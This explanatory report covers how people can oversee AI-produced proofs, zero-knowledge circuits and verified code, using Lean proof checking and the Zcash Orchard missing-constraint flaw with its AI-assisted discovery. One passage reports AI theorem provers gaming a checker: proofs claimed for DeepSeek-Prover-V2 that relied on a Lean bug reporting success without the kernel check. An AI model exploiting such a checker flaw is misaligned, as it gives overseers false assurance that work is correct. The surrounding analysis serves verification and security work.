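# Overseeing AI-produced proofs, circuits and verified code that humans cannot inspect directly

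## What a proof checker guarantees and what it leaves to people

A proof checker is a program that takes a precise statement and a purported proof of it and determines whether the proof is valid. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program or processor behaves as its designers intended. Zero-knowledge proofs rest on a similar idea. They are short cryptographic proofs that a statement is true, and they can keep the private data behind the statement hidden. Blockchains use them to validate payments, and identity applications use them to confirm facts about a person without exposing the underlying documents.

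AI systems now write material for both kinds of checking, including computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures, and much of it is too long or too intricate for a person to read line by line. Whoever has to accept or reject it, such as an auditor or the maintainer of a payment network, relies on a program that reports success. That report is usually correct, but the checker only compares a proof with a formal statement. Someone has to establish separately that the statement is the right one.

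### Circuits, constraints and witnesses

A prover produces a zero-knowledge proof, and a verifier checks it. The prover, who may be dishonest, typically claims to have carried out some computation correctly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof system works only on polynomial equations, not arbitrary programs, so developers have to re-express the computation as a set of these equations. The set is called the circuit, and each equation in it is a constraint. The witness is the set of values, usually private, that the prover chooses to satisfy the constraints. To prove that y = x⁴, for instance, a developer might write the constraints z = x² and y = z², and the prover would fill in x, z and y.

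Soundness means that the verifier accepts no false statement (strictly, a cheating prover has a negligible chance of success). Completeness means that it accepts every true statement that a prover has honestly proved. A circuit that lacks an equation it needs is under-constrained. It accepts witnesses that it should reject, so soundness fails. A circuit whose equations are too strict is over-constrained and rejects valid witnesses, so completeness fails. Kolozyan and colleagues consider soundness failures more dangerous because an attacker can use them to forge proofs of false statements and, in a payment system, create money.

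Circuit developers generally write both a set of constraints and an ordinary program, the witness generator, that computes the right values from the inputs. The two must agree, but a prover does not have to run the program. Stephens, Pailoor and Dillig point out in *Automated Verification of Consistency in Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* that any values satisfying the constraints yield a proof that the verifier will accept.

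### The "is zero" circuit

A common textbook example is a circuit that takes a number a and outputs 1 if a is zero and 0 if it is not. A comparison is not a polynomial equation, so the circuit has to exploit a fact about the arithmetic. Circuits calculate modulo a large prime, which means that numbers wrap around when they reach the prime, much as hours do on a clock. In this arithmetic every number except zero has an inverse, a partner that multiplies with it to give 1. The prover supplies a value called inv, which should be the inverse of a (or 0 when a is 0), and the circuit has these constraints:

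- out = 1 − a·inv
- a·out = 0

If the prime is 7 and a is 3, the correct value of inv is 5, because 3·5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Then out = 1 − 1 = 0, which is the right answer, and a·out = 3·0 = 0, as the circuit requires.

Suppose now that the developer forgot to write a·out = 0. Nothing in the circuit then forces inv to be the inverse of a. A prover who sets inv = 0 obtains out = 1 − 0 = 1, and the verifier accepts a proof of the false claim that 3 is zero. With the missing equation restored, 3·1 = 3, which is not 0, and the verifier rejects the claim. With so small a prime it is possible to list everything the prover could try:

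| inv | out = 1 − 3·inv (mod 7) | 3·out (mod 7) | Without a·out = 0 | With a·out = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | accepted | rejected |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | accepted | rejected |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | accepted | rejected |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | accepted | rejected |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | accepted | rejected |
| 5 (honest) | 0 | 0 | accepted | accepted |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | accepted | rejected |

The flawed circuit lets the prover reach any output, while the complete one accepts only the honest row. The argument does not depend on the numbers chosen. If a is not zero, a·out = 0 forces out to be 0, and if a is zero, out = 1 − a·inv gives 1 for any value of inv.

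The security company Veridise uses the same pair of circuits in *Non-Deterministic Witness (non-det-wit)*, the manual for one of its bug detectors. Adding one line repairs the unsound version. The detector flags both versions, including the sound one, because deciding whether the constraints suffice requires knowing what the circuit is for.

### Why honest tests cannot reveal a missing constraint

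A developer who tests the flawed circuit with honestly generated witnesses will find nothing wrong. When a = 3, the witness generator computes inv = 5, the output is 0 and the verifier accepts. Honest tests of this input cover only the row of the table where inv is 5, and the problem is in the other six rows. The other inputs from 0 to 6 also pass. A witness that satisfies all the sound circuit's equations still satisfies the rest when one is deleted, so the flawed circuit passes every honest test that the sound circuit passes. These tests give evidence about completeness, but soundness concerns every witness that a prover might invent, including those that no correct program would compute.

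A tester therefore has to alter the computation itself to expose a missing constraint. *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this automatically. The tool alters the witness generator in many ways, runs the altered versions on chosen inputs and checks whether the original constraints still accept a changed output. Any such output demonstrates a flaw. In 452 real circuits, the tool found 85 bugs, 59 of them previously unknown. It has to search selectively because real circuits use primes far too large for a table like the one above, and results for a small prime do not necessarily hold for a large one. For example, 2 + 3 is zero modulo 5 but not modulo 7.

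One of the bugs they describe also shows that reading constraints as ordinary arithmetic is misleading. A circuit in a public code library is meant to halve a number x, drop the remainder and return the result y. It requires that b = x − 2y and that b be 0 or 1. With ordinary whole numbers, these conditions give the right answer, so x = 7 gives y = 3 and b = 1. Modulo 11, however, y = 9 and b = 0 also satisfy them, because 7 − 18 = −11, which equals 0 modulo 11. A reviewer could read the equations carefully and still approve them.

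Checking that each input allows only one output is also not enough, because that output can be wrong. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes a reward by dividing an amount by a million and dropping the remainder, while its constraint requires the reward times a million to equal the amount. For an amount of 1, the program gives 0, but the constraint's only solution is the inverse of a million in the circuit's arithmetic, which is larger than the amount. A tool that searches for two outputs for the same input would miss this error.

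Many projects now use a zkVM instead of writing a new circuit for each application. A zkVM proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, using one fixed circuit for a processor. This shifts the work above from application developers to the processor's circuit, where a flaw affects every program that runs on the system. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) gives the example of a simplified processor step that takes 3 and 1 and should return 4. With one constraint missing, a record of the step returning 7 also satisfies the equations.

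### What a proof assistant checks

Searching for bad witnesses can show that a circuit is flawed, but the circuit may still be flawed if the search finds none. Ruling out bad witnesses requires a proof. For proofs about large systems, people increasingly use a proof assistant, which is software for writing a theorem and its proof in a form that lets a computer check every step. Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in this field.

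Work in Lean begins with a statement, written in a formal language together with the definitions it uses. The proof may come from a person typing each step, from small search programs called tactics, or from an AI system. In every case it becomes a proof term, a complete record of the inferences. The kernel, a small part of Lean that does nothing else, checks this record. Because the kernel checks every proof, a bug in a tactic or a mistake by an AI system cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted, so nobody needs to trust or even understand the process that found the proof.

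A proof also rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can see whether its author has added others or left a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry". The list matters because one false axiom is enough to prove anything. The Lean manual shows this with a two-line proof that 2 = 5, and notes that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

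A theorem can pass all of this and still be worthless. Consider the following, which is valid Lean:

```
theorem example_vacuous (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : n > 5) : n = 100 := by omega
```

In words, the theorem is that if a whole number n is smaller than 3 and larger than 5, then n equals 100. The proof uses omega, a tactic for simple arithmetic, which finds that the assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so 100 could be replaced with any other value and the theorem could still be proved. The kernel is right to accept the proof, since the theorem has no counterexample, and the list of axioms shows no problem. But logicians call such a theorem vacuous, because no number meets its assumptions and it therefore gives no information about any number.

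The contradiction is obvious here, but in practice it can be buried in definitions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from a project to formalise a standard reference work on mathematical functions. To check one formal statement, the project translated it back into ordinary mathematical language, and the translation was judged faithful to the original. But a later review of the proof found that two assumptions, about the completeness and the ordering of a list of zeros, could not both hold. The project then added an automatic check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still passes. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The paper acknowledges that none of the project's checks is perfect.

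Vacuous theorems also appear in the problem sets that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical certification of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Many of the variants are copies of one another, so the counts do not give an error rate. They do show that specialists who publish formal statements for others to rely on get a fair number of them wrong.

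### Four places where an error can survive

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a verified result to hold but is not itself verified. Kolozyan and colleagues stress that it varies between projects, so two results labelled "formally verified" can rest on very different assumptions. Errors can survive in four parts of it: the specification, the formal model, the checker, and everything outside the checked part.

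The specification is the precise statement of what an artifact should do. A vacuous theorem is an extreme case of a bad specification, but subtler errors also occur. For Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and Lean also defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several problems whose meaning had changed because of subtraction alone. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory with AI agents, reports three false target statements that survived multiple rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples and saw that the statements were wrong. The failed proofs gave some warning that these statements were false, whereas a statement that is true but weaker than intended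 can be proved without any such warning.

The formal model is the version of a circuit or program, written in a proof assistant, about which theorems are proved. A theorem about software is a theorem about this model, and the code that actually runs may differ from it. Pure mathematics mostly avoids this problem because its theorems are about the mathematical objects themselves. Some projects extract the model from the code with a tool, which they then have to trust. Others write the model by hand and test it against the code. Researchers who modelled part of Jolt, a zkVM, checked their tables against the real program on every input for tables with at most 2¹⁶ entries and on random inputs for larger ones, so the match for the larger tables is tested but not proved. Developers can also write the circuit inside the proof assistant from the start, which removes the gap but requires rewriting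 any existing circuit.

The checker can also be wrong, though rarely. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid and depended on a bug in Lean's kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). It had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. The kernel bug made it possible to prove any statement, according to the release note (Lean, 2026). De Moura, Lean's chief architect, concludes that independent kernels are still worth using, because the false proof needed different bugs in two programs, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. An AI system specialised in security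 later found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Finally, a proof about one component does not cover the neighbouring components, or the compiler and runtime underneath. *who watches the watchers* describes a program verified in Lean that still had two bugs, one in code that no proof covered and one in Lean's own runtime. Kolozyan and colleagues found no zkVM with a proof that covers the whole system. Most existing proofs concern the soundness of the constraints, while the witness generators and most of the surrounding cryptographic machinery remain largely unverified.

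Machines can do some of this work. Several kernels can check one proof, and a tool can extract a model. In the strictest procedure that Lean's developers recommend, a trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and a program called comparator confirms, in an isolated environment, that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. The developers list assumptions that remain, including that the statement in the trusted file contains no human error. Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is normally far less text than the proof, but the reader has to know what the theorem ought to mean.

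### What circuits can show about AI-written work

The flaws that get past checks of this kind are unusually well documented for circuits. Auditors and developers publish the flaw and often the repair, so outsiders can see which equation was missing. Circuit designers also assume that the prover will cheat, so a flaw counts even if nobody has exploited it. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in zero-knowledge systems from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of the 99 left the circuit under-constrained. The most common causes were a wrong translation of program logic into equations (34 cases) and missing constraints on inputs (25). A missing constraint in Orchard, part of the cryptocurrency Zcash, went unnoticed for years and could have allowed counterfeiting.

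The record contains only flaws that people found and chose to publish, so it probably over-represents those that are easier to detect. Many entries lack a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw is real. The record also contains little information about actual losses, because a successful forgery in a system built for privacy may leave no visible trace.

More importantly, people wrote the best-known flawed circuits. In a survey of 48 practitioners by Kolozyan and colleagues, 85% of developers reported using interactive language models, but people still led the work. Applying the record to AI-written artifacts is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others. A missing equation has the same effect whoever left it out, and honest tests will miss it in either case. But a record of human mistakes cannot show how often AI systems leave equations out, or which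 ones. An AI system may be less prone than a programmer to mistakes in modular arithmetic and more prone to errors that no one has catalogued.

The assumption of a dishonest prover seems to carry over rather well to AI systems, even those with no intention to deceive, because training that rewards a system for accepted proofs also rewards it for proofs accepted by mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, that depended on a bug in which Lean reported success without the usual kernel check. In their guidance on validating proofs, Lean's developers place unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to mislead the user.

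## The missing constraint in Zcash's Orchard circuit

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose users can hide who pays whom and how much. Hidden payments use shielded pools, separate pots of coins that each have their own cryptographic rules. Orchard, the newest pool in early 2026, opened in May 2022 and came to hold most of the hidden coins. On 29 May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby found that Orchard's circuit lacked an equation it needed. A dishonest user could have spent the same coin many times, and the network would have accepted every payment. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and dates it to the day Orchard opened.

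### What the circuit must enforce about a coin

A coin in Orchard is a record called a note. The blockchain stores only a commitment to the note, a value that fixes the note's contents without revealing them. To spend a note, the owner's wallet acts as the prover and publishes a nullifier, which works like a serial number. Nodes, the computers that run the network, act as verifiers by keeping a list of all past nullifiers and rejecting any payment that repeats one.

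For privacy, nodes cannot tell which note a nullifier belongs to, so preventing double spending depends on the circuit accepting exactly one nullifier for each note. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains that the wallet computes the nullifier from the note and a secret nullifier key. A spender who could use a different key each time would get a different nullifier, so the circuit must check that the key is correct without revealing it.

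The circuit checks the nullifier key against the address to which the note was paid. The address contains two points, g and p, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of it. When the owner created the address, the wallet derived a viewing key from the nullifier key and some other secrets, then multiplied g by the viewing key to get p. When the owner spends the note, the circuit repeats the calculation and requires the result to equal p. A wrong nullifier key produces a wrong viewing key, so the result differs from p and the proof fails.

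### The free base point

Viewing keys are far too large for repeated addition, so the circuit uses double-and-add. This method goes through the key's binary digits, doubling a running total at each step and adding the base, here g, when the digit is 1. To multiply by 13, which is 1101 in binary, it produces 1, 3, 6 and then 13 times the base. The circuit lays out these steps as rows of a table, and each row has its own entry for the base.

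An equation required the base to be the same in every row of the main loop, but no equation required it to be g. The developers had written the entries with the function `assign_advice`, which records a value supplied by the prover and adds no constraint. They needed `copy_advice`, which also requires the recorded value to equal one already in the circuit. A prover could therefore choose any single base for the whole loop.

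As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose that g is 5, p is 20 and the correct viewing key is 4, because 4 × 5 = 20. A spender who supplies the wrong key 2 should fail, because 2 × 5 = 10. But if the loop's base is unconstrained, the spender can enter 10 instead of 5 in every row. The rows then agree with one another, and the check passes because 2 × 10 = 20. The real routine is more complicated because its first and last stages do use the true base, but according to the advisory, a dishonest prover could still make the result match the address. Each wrong nullifier key then gave a new nullifier, so the network would have treated repeated spends of one note as unrelated payments.

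Four years of normal use did not expose the flaw, because honest wallets write g in every row, and tests that only follow honest behavior cannot reveal a missing constraint. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), a review that began a few days after the repair, describes this as a general hazard of Halo 2, the proof system behind Orchard. A developer can pass a value into a circuit component and assume that the component's equations use it, when the value only helps an honest prover fill in the table.

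The code may also have drawn reviewers' attention to the wrong danger. For speed, the main loop uses a shortened formula for adding points that fails in a few special cases, and its designers had to argue that those cases cannot arise in practice. The advisory accepts that argument. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide for people who work on the Orchard code, lists five recurring concerns from past audits, with these special cases first. The list does not include an unanchored base point. A reviewer could have carefully checked the special cases and seen an equation about the base, without noticing that the equation only compared the rows with each other.

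### Discovery and repair

Hornby was auditing the protocol for Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, and found the flaw with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. He also wrote a proof of concept that created counterfeit coins on a private test network. He reported the flaw the same night to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains the protocol.

| Date | Event |
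|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | Orchard opens with the flaw in its circuit |
| 29 May 2026 | Hornby finds the flaw and reports it shortly before midnight |
| 30 May | ZODL engineers confirm it and choose a repair |
| 31 May | Private contact with miners and exchanges begins |
| 1 June in North America, 2 June UTC | A soft fork disables Orchard |
| 3 June (still 2 June in the western United States) | A hard fork restores Orchard with the corrected circuit |

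To fix the bug, the engineers replaced `assign_advice` with `copy_advice` for the two coordinates of the base in the first row of the loop. This constrains the base in that row to equal g, and the existing equation extends the constraint to all the other rows.

Deploying the fix was harder because every node checks proofs against a verifying key, a compact description of the circuit built into the node's software. Adding a constraint changes the key, so nodes with the old key would reject proofs made with the corrected circuit. The whole network therefore had to switch at the same block. Such a rule change, which is incompatible with older software, is called a hard fork.

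The first step was a soft fork that banned all Orchard payments without changing the circuit. A soft fork only adds restrictions, so older software still accepts the resulting blocks. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the developers' announcement of the repair, a direct patch would have shown anyone who read the code where the flaw was. The first attempt to activate the soft fork failed. ZODL issued a second patch, which took effect about two hours later than planned, and Orchard then stayed closed for roughly a day.

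Nodes still have to keep the old verifying key for payments made before the hard fork, because legitimate payments from those four years carry proofs made with the old circuit. The repair therefore stopped new forgeries but would have left any earlier ones in place.

### Two accounts of the possible damage

The organisations involved described the danger differently. In Shielded Labs' account, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) wrote that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC, Zcash's currency, within Orchard and that nobody would have detected it. The advisory describes double spending inside Orchard but rules out unbounded inflation of the overall supply. The Zcash Foundation, which builds the Zebra node program, also stressed that the total supply was safe, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to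 Prove ZEC Supply*.

The accounts are compatible. They differ because of the turnstile, a rule that the total taken out of a pool cannot exceed the total put in. Amounts inside a shielded pool are hidden, but amounts that enter or leave it are public, so every node can keep a running balance and reject any block that would break the rule. Zcash's nodes have enforced the turnstile since May 2019.

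Suppose users deposit 100 coins in a pool and a forger creates another 40 inside it. All 140 coins appear valid, but the network allows only 100 to leave. If the forger withdraws 40, the honest owners can withdraw only 60 of their 100. They lose 40 coins, even though the currency's total supply is still correct.

The turnstile thus limits the damage to the pool's balance, but that balance is large. Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm, put it at about 3.66 million ZEC in late July 2026, worth roughly $1.7 billion. Assurances that the supply was intact were correct, but holders could still have been left with coins they couldn't withdraw from the pool.

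The July advisory describes a second effect that neither of the June announcements mentions. An attacker who knew the details of another person's note could have forged the authorisation to spend it, though in practice they would probably have needed the owner's viewing key. An attacker who had broken into the computer linked to a hardware wallet, a separate device that guards the spending key, might have been able to bypass the device's protection. Such theft moves coins without creating any, so the turnstile cannot detect it.

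For part of this period, the turnstile itself was less reliable than it appeared. In August 2024, a new version of zcashd, Zcash's original node program, introduced a bug that could switch off turnstile checks when a node received a duplicate block header, which could happen in normal operation. Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues (2026) announced the fix in April 2026 in *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated*, and noted that an attacker could not profit from the bug without a separate counterfeiting flaw. Such a flaw already existed, but nobody involved knew of it for another six weeks. Nodes running Zebra still enforced the turnstile rule, so a block that broke it would have visibly split the network, and no such split occurred. The limit on the damage held, but for about 20 months it depended partly on Zcash having two independently written node programs.

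### Past exploitation and the Ironwood pool

A forged Orchard payment looks exactly like an honest one because the forger cheats only by choosing private values, which the proof hides by design. According to OSV's advisory, analysts can look for odd patterns, such as many payments that split and later recombine coins, but these patterns don't conclusively distinguish forgery from normal activity.

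The turnstile has never recorded an excess withdrawal, but this is limited evidence that nobody forged coins. In the example above, it would not have flagged the forger's withdrawal of 40 coins. BlockSec points out that an attacker could have withdrawn small amounts over a long time, and that the shortfall would appear only when honest users together tried to withdraw more than remained.

Wilcox and colleagues judge exploitation unlikely, because the flaw had escaped many skilled cryptographers, Hornby is unusually expert and had the newest tools, and the repair came within days of the discovery. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that few people could have found it. But a criminal who did find it would have kept quiet, and the flaw had been in place for four years before the repair. Wilcox and colleagues themselves say that users should not have to rely on their assessment. The security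 writer Schneier (2026) says more bluntly in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* that there is no way of knowing whether anyone used the flaw to steal. Even without a known theft, the doubt hurt ZEC, which lost more than 40% of its value after the disclosure.

Zcash's developers responded with a new pool called Ironwood, which opened on 28 July 2026. It uses the corrected Orchard circuit with minor changes, and machine-checked proofs now support that circuit. The Orchard pool now allows only withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). Anyone who wants to spend an Orchard coin must therefore withdraw it through the turnstile, which counts it. Before this change, a counterfeit coin could circulate inside Orchard indefinitely without being counted.

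This guarantees that coins outside Orchard can never exceed the legitimate supply, but it does not by itself separate genuine coins from counterfeits. If Orchard contains counterfeits, they can leave as freely as genuine coins until the balance runs out, and whoever is last to leave bears the loss. One reader on the forum where Shielded Labs announced its plan worried that a quick forger would withdraw before the honest owners. Galaxy Research notes that this risk gives users a reason to move early, while privacy gives them a reason to wait, because the first arrivals in a new pool have fewer other users to hide among. By 30 July, about 11% of the balance had moved, and about 3.29 million ZEC remained in Orchard.

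If Orchard empties without a violation, that would not prove that nobody ever used the flaw, although Galaxy Research expects it would. Theft would leave the totals unchanged. Some honest owners have also presumably lost their keys and will never withdraw, so an equal number of counterfeit coins could leave in place of theirs and the accounts would still balance. An empty Orchard would show that the public supply is right and that no owner able to withdraw had been turned away for lack of funds, which matters more to most holders than whether anyone ever used the flaw.

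### An earlier flaw in the published construction

Zcash had dealt with a similar case before, a counterfeiting flaw in Sprout, its original shielded pool. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that then developed Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018. The company told very few people, removed the flaw in October 2018 as part of a planned upgrade that replaced the proof system, and disclosed it in February 2019.

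The Sprout flaw had a different cause from Orchard's. Sprout used a proof system that academic cryptographers had published in 2014, and their description of its setup procedure was wrong. The procedure produced extra values that an honest prover did not need and that a dishonest one could use to prove false statements. Zcash's programmers had followed the paper, so a reviewer who compared the code with it would have found that they agreed. Perfect equations in the circuit would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the proof system that turns those equations into proofs. In Orchard, the published design was sound and the code departed from it, so a careful enough comparison of the two could have revealed the error.

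Both flaws survived for years in a system that specialists had studied closely, and in both cases the system's privacy prevented anyone from ruling out past exploitation. The company took almost eight months to remove the Sprout flaw and more than three further months to disclose it, whereas the Orchard repair and disclosure took less than a week. Keeping a flaw secret for many months is harder to justify if others with similar AI tools may find it in the meantime.

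### What the human reviews covered

Security firms had reviewed Orchard, or code close to it, at least four times. The first two reviews took place before an upgrade called NU5 opened the pool. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) describes the review by the consultancy NCC Group, and the cryptography company QEDIT examined the upgrade in the same year. Later, NCC Group (2023) audited the Zebra node program, and Least Authority audited a proposed extension of Orchard.

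| Review | Date | What it covered | Orchard's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alimi and colleagues | March to November 2021 | Protocol specification, curve arithmetic, keys, notes, transaction formats | Excluded in the scope list, but an appendix puts the whole Orchard package in scope |
| QEDIT | April to September 2021 | Halo 2, the Orchard protocol and its cryptographic components | Included |
| NCC Group (2023) | 2023 | Zebra as a program for checking the blockchain | Not the focus |
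| Least Authority | January 2025 | Changes to Orchard for additional types of asset | Excluded, because others had reviewed it |

Electric Coin Co.'s *NU5 security assessments complete* announced that neither of the 2021 reviews had found a serious or critical issue. However, the NCC report does not support the conclusion that two teams had independently approved the circuit. Its summary lists the Orchard package "with the exception of the 'circuit' part". An appendix describes the whole package as in scope, but the multiplication routine is not among the elements it names as having received particular attention.

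NCC's reviewers did study a double-and-add routine for the same curves, but it was in the ordinary curve library, which calculates with points outside any circuit. They judged that library mathematically correct, apart from some functions that Orchard did not use, and warned that the time its multiplication takes could leak information about a secret number. The missing equation was possible only in the circuit version, because there the prover supplies the intermediate values that ordinary code would compute for itself, and equations must constrain them.

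QEDIT's review is therefore the clearest case of reviewers examining the relevant circuit and missing the flaw. The team worked intermittently for about five months, and the circuit was one of six areas under review, along with an entire proof system and several cryptographic algorithms. The public record doesn't show how much of that time the team spent on the multiplication routine. *Audits and Historical Issues* also lists reviews by Trail of Bits in 2021 and Least Authority in 2022, but these entries are uncertain because its descriptions of the NCC and QEDIT reviews conflict with those firms' own documents.

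The people best placed to notice the flaw also knew these reviews well. NCC prepared its 2021 report for eight named members of the Zcash team, including Hornby, who found the flaw, and Jack Grigg, Daira-Emma Hopwood and Kris Nuttycombe, who led the repair in 2026.

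## AI audits of Zcash before and after the discovery

People had several chances to notice the missing constraint in Orchard's circuit, and AI systems had at least one. In spring 2026, two teams were searching Zcash's code with language models. Least Authority, the security firm that had reviewed a proposed extension of Orchard in 2025, ran AI agents over five code repositories and sent its final reports on 29 May. Taylor Hornby found the flaw that day with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. In June, Anthropic searched the protocol with another model, Claude Mythos, and reportedly found no other serious flaws.

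Nobody designed these reviews as an experiment, and they differ in model, instructions, staff and time. But they cover much of the same code, which contained a serious flaw that any of the earlier searches could have caught.

### Least Authority's broad search

Zcash Community Grants, a funding programme, requested the audit to explore how AI could help review a large body of code while people still checked every result. The audit covered two node programs, zcashd and Zebra, and three code libraries, `librustzcash`, `orchard` and `halo2`. The firm looked for problems ranging from leaked wallet keys to ways of crashing a node, and paid particular attention to the soundness of the proof system. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

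In the simplest strategy, an agent searched a whole repository for one concrete problem that was backed by evidence and not yet listed in a shared table of leads. A second strategy added a threat model (a description of who might attack the software and how) based on documentation, bug reports and past advisories. A third narrowed the threat model to particular attacks and selected areas of the code. For each lead, the agents described the code involved, sketched the attack and proposed a repair.

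The auditors then checked whether anyone had already reported the problem, tried to confirm it with test inputs or a proof of concept, and read the evidence themselves before rating it by impact and likelihood. Of the seven weeks, about two went on building the tools, two or three on collecting leads and three on sorting them and writing reports. People thus spent at least as long checking the agents' output as the agents spent producing it. The firm rejected a large number of leads as duplicates or false alarms and confirmed 47 issues:

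| Repository | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `zebra` | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| `zcash` (zcashd) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| `orchard` | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| `halo2` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `librustzcash` | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 6 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 47 |

Two findings in the firm's interim reports turned out to match private advisories that Zcash's developers were already working on, which is some outside confirmation that the method finds real problems.

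The routine with the missing constraint was within the scope, since BlockSec places it in the `halo2` repository. It is harder to tell whether any agent examined it closely, because Least Authority's public summary gives only counts of issues. One of the two `halo2` issues has a high rating, but the timing makes it very unlikely that this was the Orchard flaw. Least Authority had already sent its most serious findings to Zcash developers in interim reports, one of which covered `halo2`, but the developers began their emergency response only after Hornby contacted them on the night of 29 May. The firm also says that it had no opportunity to use Opus 4.8. If it had found the flaw without that model, it would very likely have said so.

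The audit found real problems, and `halo2` had the fewest of the five repositories. That low count could mean that the code was good or that the models were bad at reading circuits, and the table doesn't show which. A Zcash developer who read it on the morning of 29 May could easily have been reassured.

### Hornby's targeted review

Shielded Labs had hired Hornby in April for ongoing research on Zcash's security, so his search overlapped with Least Authority's. He combined AI with traditional methods from the start, according to Wilcox and colleagues, and built his own harness, the software that gives a model code and instructions and collects the results. When Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, he used it in what they call a "highly targeted review" of the Orchard circuit, and he found the flaw the next day. The model also helped him write the proof of concept.

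Wilcox and colleagues give neither the cost of this work nor the number of runs it took, and refer readers to Hornby's report and work log for details of the flaw. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026), a second-hand source, reports that it took six hours from the start of the search to reach a working proof of concept. It also reports that the model found the flaw only when directed at the multiplication routine, and missed it three times out of four in broader runs.

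QuillAudits, which sells security audits, cites no source for these figures, and its last two statements are slightly inconsistent. If a model misses a flaw in three out of four broad runs, it finds the flaw in the fourth, so narrow direction was not strictly necessary. The weaker claim that a broad search usually fails but sometimes works is plausible, because a language model's output varies from run to run. But if the figure comes from only four runs, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

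Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* gives a rough idea of what such searches cost. It describes an attempt in April 2026 to use older models to find several software flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding. Scanning a single file cost less than $30 in every run, so a team can afford to search an important file many times. Least Authority's three weeks of sorting and writing suggest that paying people to check the results is harder to afford.

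### The model and the expert

Much of the press took the discovery as a sign that AI had overtaken human auditors. Paganini (2026) credits the model in his title, *Claude Opus Found a Four-Year-Old Hole in Zcash's Privacy Layer*, although his text makes clear that Hornby was using it. He calls the speed of the discovery embarrassing. The basic facts support this view, since the new model took a day to find a flaw that specialists had missed for four years.

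QuillAudits suggests that human reviewers missed the gap because they read a circuit piece by piece, and each piece of the multiplication routine looked right by itself. Finding it required tracing where each value in the table came from, through hundreds of rows and several kinds of equation. QuillAudits adds that people do this tracing unreliably, whereas a model can repeat it for as long as someone pays for the computing time.

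Hornby's history is probably the best evidence that the model mattered. He had known Zcash's design for years, and since April he had been looking for exactly this kind of problem with the AI tools then available. The model changed between 27 May and 29 May, while his expertise stayed the same.

BlockSec instead credits both Hornby and the model. It says Hornby built the framework and directed the search while the model checked individual constraints. It argues that neither would have been enough alone, because years of expert review and AI-only runs with older models had both failed to find the flaw. BlockSec sells expert reviews, so this conclusion suits its business, but Hornby did make a real contribution. He aimed the model at the circuit, where a mistake can let someone create money, instead of spreading the search over five repositories. He also tested the result with a working forgery,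 which was much harder to dismiss than a report alone. Least Authority's agents had raised many false alarms about the same code, so an untested report that Orchard coins could be forged might have looked like another one.

There is a gap in BlockSec's argument, however. The AI-only runs that failed used older models, so they cannot show that Opus 4.8 would have failed without an expert. Separating the two influences requires results for both generations of model, each with a broad and a narrow target:

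| | Broad search | Search aimed at the circuit |
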